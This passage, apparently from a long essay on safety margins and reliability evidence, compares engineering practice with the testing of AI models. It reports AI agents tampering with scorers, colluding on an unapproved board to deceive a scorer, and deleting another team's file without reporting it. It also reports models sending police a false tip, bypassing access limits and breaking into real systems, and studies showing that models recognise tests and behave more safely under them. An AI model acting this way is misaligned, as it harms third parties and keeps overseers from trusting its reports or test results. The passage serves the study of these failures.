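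Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results, and the total is 10 above the point where the label changes. An opponent who shifts every pixel by 0.0067 in whichever direction lowers the total will reduce it by $150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.0067$, which is just over 10, so the label flips. If shifts of the same size go up or down at random, they nearly cancel out and typically change the total by only about 0.026.

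The margin in this example is nearly 400 times the uncertainty from random noise, but only about equal to the disturbance a deliberate opponent can cause. A bell curve does not describe an opponent who looks for the worst direction. Measuring the margin as a distance may still be useful when the disturbance is random, as with a noisy sensor, but not for text, which has no suitable measure of distance.

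**Capability below a danger threshold.** A model that cannot plan a break-in cannot help anyone carry one out, so capability is closer to the cause of harm. Suppose a model completes 30 of a developer's 100 practice break-ins, and experts think a model that can complete 60 could help attackers get into a real power company. The margin is 30. Better tools and prompts might add 15 to the score, and the true threshold might be 15 lower than the experts think, so the total uncertainty $U$ is also 30 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is only 1.

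The 15 points that better tools might add are an elicitation gap, the difference between what testers have got a model to do and what it can do. The testers could shrink the gap by building better tools. If the score then rises to 40, with perhaps 5 more points to find, the margin and $U$ are both 20. The testers know more about the model, but the ratio has not improved, because points that were uncertain have now been lost from the margin. Had the score stayed at 30, the ratio would have risen to 1.5.

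Estimating the threshold is harder. Engineers can find a wing's threshold by loading it until it breaks, but nobody will let a model help with a real attack to find out what score is enough. Developers have therefore had to act without knowing which side of the threshold their models were on. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping with biological and other weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later. In QMU terms, the uncertainty had become as large as the margin, and both companies acted as if they had no margin.

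Airbus could restore its margin by adding metal. An AI company sells capability, so each better model tends to use up more of the margin, and once the margin is gone the company has to rely on safeguards instead. Keeping a model weak can also reduce the margin against a different kind of failure, because a weak model is more likely to misread an instruction or delete the wrong file.

One kind of margin is the extra money, skill or computation that someone would need to reach the threshold where the model gives dangerous help. Engineers can compare this directly with what attackers are likely to have.

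Researchers have begun to measure these margins for AI models. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. In the same month, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported on models trained without most of the text relevant to biological weapons. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. AISI, the British institute, measured the strength of safeguards by how long its experts took to defeat them. Finding a general way round the protections against biological misuse took about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

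Effort changes by factors, so it makes sense to compare logarithms. If testers have spent the equivalent of a million dollars without reaching the threshold, and the attackers they worry about have 10,000 dollars, the margin is a factor of 100, or 2 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If better methods might make the work ten times cheaper within a year, the uncertainty $U$ is 1 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.

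The tail of this distribution may be very long. A failed attempt shows only that one team's methods did not work with that much effort, and a new idea could suddenly cut the effort needed a thousandfold. The models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information when a user put it in the prompt, which takes far less work than 300 million tokens of training. Later attackers may also need much less effort than the first, because a prompt that took 7 hours to find can be copied in seconds.

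Even so, effort looks like the best of the three for deliberate misuse, because it is measured in the same units as the attackers' resources. It doesn't help when a model causes harm that nobody was trying to cause. For both capability and effort, developers could adopt the count of surprises by publishing how often their testers judged something to be beyond a model's reach, and how often a user then got the model to do it after release.

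### Margins in AI rules and company policies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When it then decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, for abilities that the tests may have missed, and for safeguards that users might get round.

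These are sensible sources of uncertainty, and the second is the elicitation gap. But the code doesn't specify a size for the margin, a formula for it or a way to combine the three sources. A company must judge what margin is appropriate to the risk and justify its choice to the regulator.

Company policies were more precise at first. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, measured its buffer in effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in method. The company planned warning tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. It would run the tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. A model that narrowly passed one round could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become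 dangerous.

That happens to be the same factor used for aircraft, but much less experience supports it. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompting and access to tools. Most improved performance on a relevant test by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase. If one such technique were discovered just after a round of tests, it could use up the whole buffer.

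Later policies rely less on fixed numbers. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version keeps early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, but sets no general size for the gap between that threshold and the dangerous level. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 describes its High and Critical thresholds in words and has no numerical buffer. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is acceptable.

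| Rule or method | What it measures | Required distance from failure | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft strength rules | Load on the structure | Must hold 1.5 times the limit load | Tests to the ultimate load, or calculation that earlier tests support |
| QMU for warheads | One quantity for each item on the watch list | $M$ well above $U$, with no agreed ratio | Simulation, old nuclear tests and expert review |
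| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Effective compute | A factor of 6 | Tests after each fourfold increase and every three months |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Results of early-warning tests | An alert threshold that the company chooses | Regular repetition of the tests |
| EU code of practice | The developer's own risk tiers | An appropriate margin, with no number | The developer's justification to the regulator |

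A vague buffer can still be useful. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the level the company considered dangerous. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The company acted before it believed the buffer was used up, although an outsider could not have calculated how much of it was left.

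The precise number in the aircraft rule also depends on the hazard staying stable, which AI developers can't count on. The strongest gust over the Pacific changes little from decade to decade, so a margin that was ample in 1934 can still be ample today. An AI developer's margin shrinks as models and methods improve, and shrinks faster when progress speeds up.

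## What test results and operating records can prove

Engineers can also estimate how often a machine fails by counting its failures, even if they don't know its margins. A long record with no failures is evidence that failures are rare, and engineers can use the length of that record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a machine fails with the same unknown probability $p$ in every trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

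$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ trials would pass without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $3/n$. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1 in 100. Wilks' 59 reactor runs come from the same calculation, since 3/59 is about 5 per cent. One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

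The rule applies to hours as well as trials. Aviation regulators want each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on a rough calculation from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours, with about a tenth caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. Dividing that tenth among an assumed hundred kinds of catastrophic failure gives one in a billion hours for each. To demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

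Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) concludes that testing cannot practically show that the computers that fly aircraft are reliable enough, then examines two ways around this problem. One is to record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix each fault, and extrapolate the trend. If software fails after 10 hours, then after 100 and then after 1,000, the next failure might come after 10,000. But a claim about a billion hours would extrapolate far beyond any observed failure.

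The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if their failures were independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions of one program written separately at two universities. In a million test cases, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To measure the true rate of joint failures, engineers would have to run the versions together for about as long as the testing they had hoped to avoid.

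Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how long a clean record is likely to continue. If an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for $T$ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

After a thousand failure-free hours, a system has an even chance of completing another thousand without failure. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would need 19,000 failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of one failure in a billion hours prompted their argument. Aviation regulators have since kept that target for aircraft systems but do not ask anyone to measure a failure rate for software. Instead, they require a strict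 development process, assuming that careful work leaves few dangerous faults.

### Starting from other evidence

Besides the test results, assessors usually know who wrote the software, how the team checked it and how similar products have performed. In Bayesian statistics, they use this knowledge to give each possible failure rate a prior probability, then raise the probability of the rates that fit the test results and lower the others.

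Few assessors could honestly state a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from them. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the method uses the test results to update every prior consistent with those beliefs, then gives the least favourable answer.

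Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the software controlling a reactor's emergency shutdown has no fault that could stop it working. The claim to be established is that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 occasions. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief falls on a failure rate just above that limit, because tests are least likely to expose such a rate. After $n$ clean tests, the confidence in the claim is at least

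$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-0.0001)^n}.$$

An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 tests reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 7,500 tests without failure, compared with 30,000 under the $3/n$ rule. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same prior belief reduces the testing needed from three billion hours to about 750 million, which is still impractical. A feasible test of 10,000 hours would raise the assessor's confidence from 90 per cent to only 90.0001 per cent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, so the method shows how much the result depends on expert judgement but cannot remove that dependence.

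The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a longer record without failures can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence when the other evidence is weak.

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system fails once in 100,000 independent tests. The other 1 per cent is the chance that it fails once in 1,000, with tests so alike that if one passes, they all pass. A million tests then pass. The good system would pass them all about once in 22,000 attempts, and the bad one 99.9 per cent of the time. The assessor should now be 99.5 per cent sure that the system is the bad one, because such a clean record is much more likely if the tests kept repeating one another.

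### What a clean record takes for granted

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the trials resemble actual use. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, carried guidance software that had worked on real Ariane 4 flights. But Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software grew too large for the space the programmers had allotted to it, and the rocket broke up within about 40 seconds of launch.

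The rule also applies only while the system stays the same. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Years of trouble-free running on those computers were not evidence that the update was safe.

Finally, an operating record includes a failure only if somebody notices it. Faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, could make money seem to be missing from a branch's accounts. Managers treated the shortfalls as theft or carelessness, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches. For years, the official record attributed the shortfalls to dishonest staff and described Horizon as reliable.

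If people notice each failure with probability $d$, a record of $n$ trials with no noticed failures limits the true failure rate only to $3/(dn)$. If they notice 1 failure in 10, they need ten times as many trials to support the same claim as they would if they noticed every failure.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have one of the best public records of any machine that relies on neural networks. Waymo, the American company with the most driverless experience, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

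| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with injuries, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had. Waymo took the human rates from police records and adjusted them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, and the airbag figures, which have no such correction, also show an 82 per cent reduction. Errors in the records could not easily explain so large a difference. But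 the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could be much safer than the average and still be worse than a careful driver.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the $3/n$ rule to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Counting one fatal crash raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and counting two raises it to about 580 million. Waymo publishes no separate comparison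 for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

In November 2026 the cars failed in a way that none of these figures measures. Several drove into a stretch of Californian freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

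These failures are compatible with an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a useful figure. It also counts only crashes, so it omits a car that drives into a closed road and hits nothing, however dangerous the mistake was.

Even a complete count would give an average dominated by ordinary driving. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual hazard. The cars would have met it in only about 27,000 of their 271.3 million miles. If they had never failed there, the $3/n$ rule would put the upper limit on their failure rate at about one per 9,000 miles of that hazard, which is weak evidence of safety. The published results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent below the human figure, but its rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below.

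Cars that share software also share its faults. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while another vehicle was towing it at an angle. Both cars had misjudged where the truck would go. The first crash made the second likely, whereas a human driver's mistake at that spot would have been little evidence of how the next driver would do.

### Records and software updates

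Waymo's 271 million miles combine driving by all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. If each release is a new system, its record starts at zero, and it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. A fleet that covers millions of miles a week could drive that far in weeks. Showing that the release matches the human average for deaths would take much longer, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

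Most updates change little, so treating every release as entirely new is too harsh. In 2020 Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor believes, but is not certain, that a new version is at least as reliable as the old one. If the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the update made nothing worse, the old version's record alone cannot support more than about 90 per cent confidence in the new version, however many miles it covers.

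Waymo decides whether to approve each software release using a safety case and a set of tests, both separate from the crash comparison. It later uses the crash record to check whether those decisions were sound. This is a sensible use of pooled data because a long run of good releases is evidence about the company's approval process, even when it is weak evidence about the newest release.

### Cheating rates that are easy to measure

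Each test of a language model takes seconds, so a developer can quickly collect a large $n$, but users send far more prompts. In 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A million tests without a failure would not rule out a rate of 3 failures per million prompts, which at that traffic would be 7,500 failures a day.

Some failures are still common enough to count directly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the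 deletion.

The cheating rates, averaged over 25 scenarios, range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the Google model cheat within three runs, but would need about 375 runs for the same chance of seeing the OpenAI model cheat.

The figures are less precise than they look. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which helps to measure how a model behaves in that scenario, but only more scenarios would show how it behaves in situations the testers did not think of.

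A rate measured on one agent may also not hold for agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see what their teammates had submitted. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

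In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A developer who measured a rate of about 2 per cent on isolated agents and multiplied it by the number of agents in use could underestimate the number that cheat by a factor of twenty. The failures would also come in clusters, which breaks the assumption that one trial does not affect another.

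Testers cannot always be sure that their agents are isolated. Faisal reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, although they were supposed to work separately. The agents were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Hydrologists estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. They use extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

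A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's reply to it will show some unwanted behaviour. This can be far too small to measure by counting replies. But a tester who is worried about one particular reply can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. If the reply has ten tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, its probability is about one in ten million.

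Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of prompts grow in a regular way with the number of prompts. If $p_n$ is the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts, then roughly

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the tester fits $C$ and $k$ to the most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose $-\ln p_n$ is 16 for 100 prompts and 8 for 1,000, so that it halves with every tenfold increase. Extending the pattern gives these forecasts:

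| Number of prompts | $-\ln p_n$ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But the forecast is that a million prompts would include at least one that produces the dangerous reply more than a third of the time.

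Small errors in the fit grow quickly. If $-\ln p_n$ really falls to 60 per cent of its value, not 50, with each tenfold increase, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 6 per cent rather than 14. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts, up to a thousand times the size of the test. When they forecast the risk of a model giving out dangerous chemical or biological information, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For misaligned actions, such as seeking power, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

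A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is useful to a developer who otherwise has only a test that found no failures, though it would be far too imprecise for the strength of a wing. It can separate a risk that will probably appear in the first week of use from one that may never appear. The remaining 14 per cent of forecasts had larger errors, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which ones they are.

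The method needs a test set that reaches far enough into the tail for the pattern to hold, and user prompts that come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the calculation after release. A developer who tracks the highest elicitation probability in live traffic can see whether the forecast is holding and act before the probability gets too high.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk more directly, from the share $F$ of test prompts whose elicitation probability is below some danger level. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds that level is $1 - F^n$. If 1 test prompt in 1,000 exceeds it, the chance for 5,000 new prompts is 99.3 per cent. The formula needs no fitted curve, but if no test prompt exceeds the level, it gives a risk of zero for any number of new prompts. The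 trial used 7,725 prompts, 30 per cent for estimation and the rest to stand in for later use. These were 309 questions, each worded 25 ways, so the later prompts were probably more like the earlier ones than real users' prompts would be.

### Users who look for failures

All these limits and forecasts assume that the prompts in use are effectively drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts, which is not true of a malicious user's prompts.

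A lock with six digits has a million combinations, so a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief can set the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 tries, even though still only one combination in a million opens the lock. A language model's replies can help a user in the same way, because a partial answer or a weaker refusal shows which attempts are getting closer. The $3/n$ rule puts an upper bound on the share of prompts that fail, but the danger from a determined user depends on how easily that person can find a prompt that fails.

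In public competitions where Gray Swan pays people to find failures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The overall success rate describes neither this group nor the 3,329 people who never succeeded, and it would change if more skilled people joined, even if the models stayed the same.

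Developers can also search for failures, using people or programs that adjust a prompt step by step. Jones and colleagues note that this can produce prompts so unusual that no user would write them, and can miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place. A search also doesn't provide a failure rate. But if a capable team finds nothing after a stated amount of work, the developer learns something about how much effort an attacker needs. AISI measured this effort by timing its experts' attacks on safeguards.

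### Failures that Anthropic found late

A recorded failure rate is also too low if some failures went unnoticed. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running an automated test in which it made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

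The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The company disclosed the case on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Federal, state or local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

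An earlier, more serious set of incidents showed how incomplete a search for failures can be. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. A partner's faulty set-up had connected the tests to the internet, while Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a whole set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

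Until then, any count of such incidents for January would have been zero. Choosing the wrong transcripts to scan had the same effect as using a monitor that failed to recognise a break-in.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to rule out a detection rate of one half, because a scan that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. The four also came from tests that were built by the same partner and shared the same fault, and they may have been unusually easy to recognise.

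Automatic scoring can hide failures by recording them as successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If the scorer accepts a result obtained by cheating, the model appears to have an ability it may lack, and the cheating goes unrecorded.

Developers can measure how much their monitors miss by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour among the real ones and counting how many the monitors detect. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor catches at least 95 per cent of such transcripts, Anthropic would have to plant 59 and the monitor would have to detect them all. The planted cases would also have to resemble the real failures, including those nobody has noticed yet.

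## Testing systems that may recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the system behaves differently because somebody is testing it. Engineers who test structures can ignore this possibility. A rig may hold a wing in places where nothing holds it in flight, but a given load bends the wing by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring, because the wing cannot detect the test or respond to it.

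A machine with sensors and a computer has both. In the best-known case, Volkswagen used them to cheat.

### Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory

Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the driven wheels on rollers and the driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of such a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, a car can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the steering wheel.

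When Volkswagen's software detected signs of a test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Under US law, such software is a defeat device.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the tests that exposed the fraud, though it was not looking for fraud. It wanted to show European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which did the work for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between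 California and Washington State (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*).

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the US limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while a third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's laboratory. Repeating that laboratory test a thousand times would have produced a thousand passes and, by the $3/n$ rule, an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would have been worthless for predicting emissions on the road.

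The ICCT reported its findings to the regulators in 2014. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software change, which barely helped. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September.

A car can pollute much more on the road than in the laboratory even without software that detects the test. ICCT (2014) studied 15 recent diesel cars from several makers over 97 trips, 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres, and found that their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. A car whose engine is tuned only for the speeds and temperatures of the official test can pass it and still pollute heavily on the road. Language models have the same problem when developers train them on material that closely resembles the tests.

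European officials were already preparing a road test when the scandal broke, and most of the cars in the 2014 study came from members of the group drafting the test. From September 2017, new types of diesel car had to complete a trip of 90 to 120 minutes, divided about equally between town, country roads and motorway. The road limit was 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. From 2020 the multiple for new types was 1.5, with the extra half allowing for errors in the portable instruments. The road test was more realistic than the laboratory test but less precise. It also has limits on temperature and altitude, so a maker could still tune an engine for the permitted range and neglect its emissions on colder days.

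### How well language models recognise tests

Test recognition is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. The text of a language model's test often contains clues, such as a multiple-choice format, an invented company or a password left in plain view. Models also train on public text, including papers about how researchers test models.

The simplest way to measure recognition is to ask the model. In 2025 Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked them how likely each transcript was to come from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

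If the ratings for tests and for real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, a model with a score of 0.83 would classify 75 per cent of each correctly using the best cut-off, and a model with a score of 0.95 would classify 88 per cent.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested tells it that it may be in a test. Researchers therefore also use a probe, which doesn't require asking the model about testing. A probe is a simple formula applied to the network's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes a prompt. Researchers record the activations for many prompts labelled "test" or "real use", and fit one weight to each number so that the weighted total separates the two groups. They then try the formula on new prompts.

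*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal recognition of tests grew with model size across four families of models. If that trend continues, future models may recognise tests that current models do not.

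However, a probe may have learned to detect multiple-choice questions instead of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models from seven families, checked for this by rewriting the prompts. The signal remained, so format does not explain all of it. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the network contains information that distinguishes tests from real use, not that the network uses this information to choose its reply.

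### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which models often behaved more safely in replies that mentioned a possible test. This correlation is weak evidence that recognising a test causes the safer behaviour. A crude request for help with a crime is easy to recognise as a test and easy to refuse, so recognition and refusal would occur together even if neither affected the other.

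Better experiments change whether the model recognises a test while keeping the request the same. Researchers have added remarks about testing to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert rule-breaking changed. Others have altered the model's internal activations directly, a method called steering. They subtract the average activations for real use from the average for tests, then shift the model's activations along the resulting direction or against it. This also changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size of the effect, and whether behaviour improved or worsened, varied between models. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test.

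Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. During safety tests, the model had often said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, some kinds of harmful behaviour became more common, so the model's good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, cited the study in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his plans.

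The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared different replies to the same prompt. Replies that treated the prompt as a test of the model's abilities were more likely to comply with the request, while replies that mentioned a safety test followed a different pattern. A developer who reports only how often a model mentions testing combines both kinds of reply, so the total may fall while the part that matters for safety stays the same.

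Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device deliberately, but Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training could produce something similar in a model without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a safety rule to finish a task and loses 50 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 1 violation in 10, the average penalty is 5 points, so training rewards breaking the rule. If the monitor catches 9 in 10 during separate safety training, the average penalty is 45 points, so that training rewards obedience. An agent that can tell the two settings apart collects the most points by obeying the rule in safety training and breaking it in the other setting. More training would then make the agent more skilful at breaking the rule.

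This argument is based on incentives, not on observation of a finished model. It holds only if the agent finds violations that benefit it and can tell the settings apart reliably enough to exploit the difference. The evidence on test recognition makes the second condition plausible.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could weaken a test record. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate $p$ in the rest and in real use. After $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that

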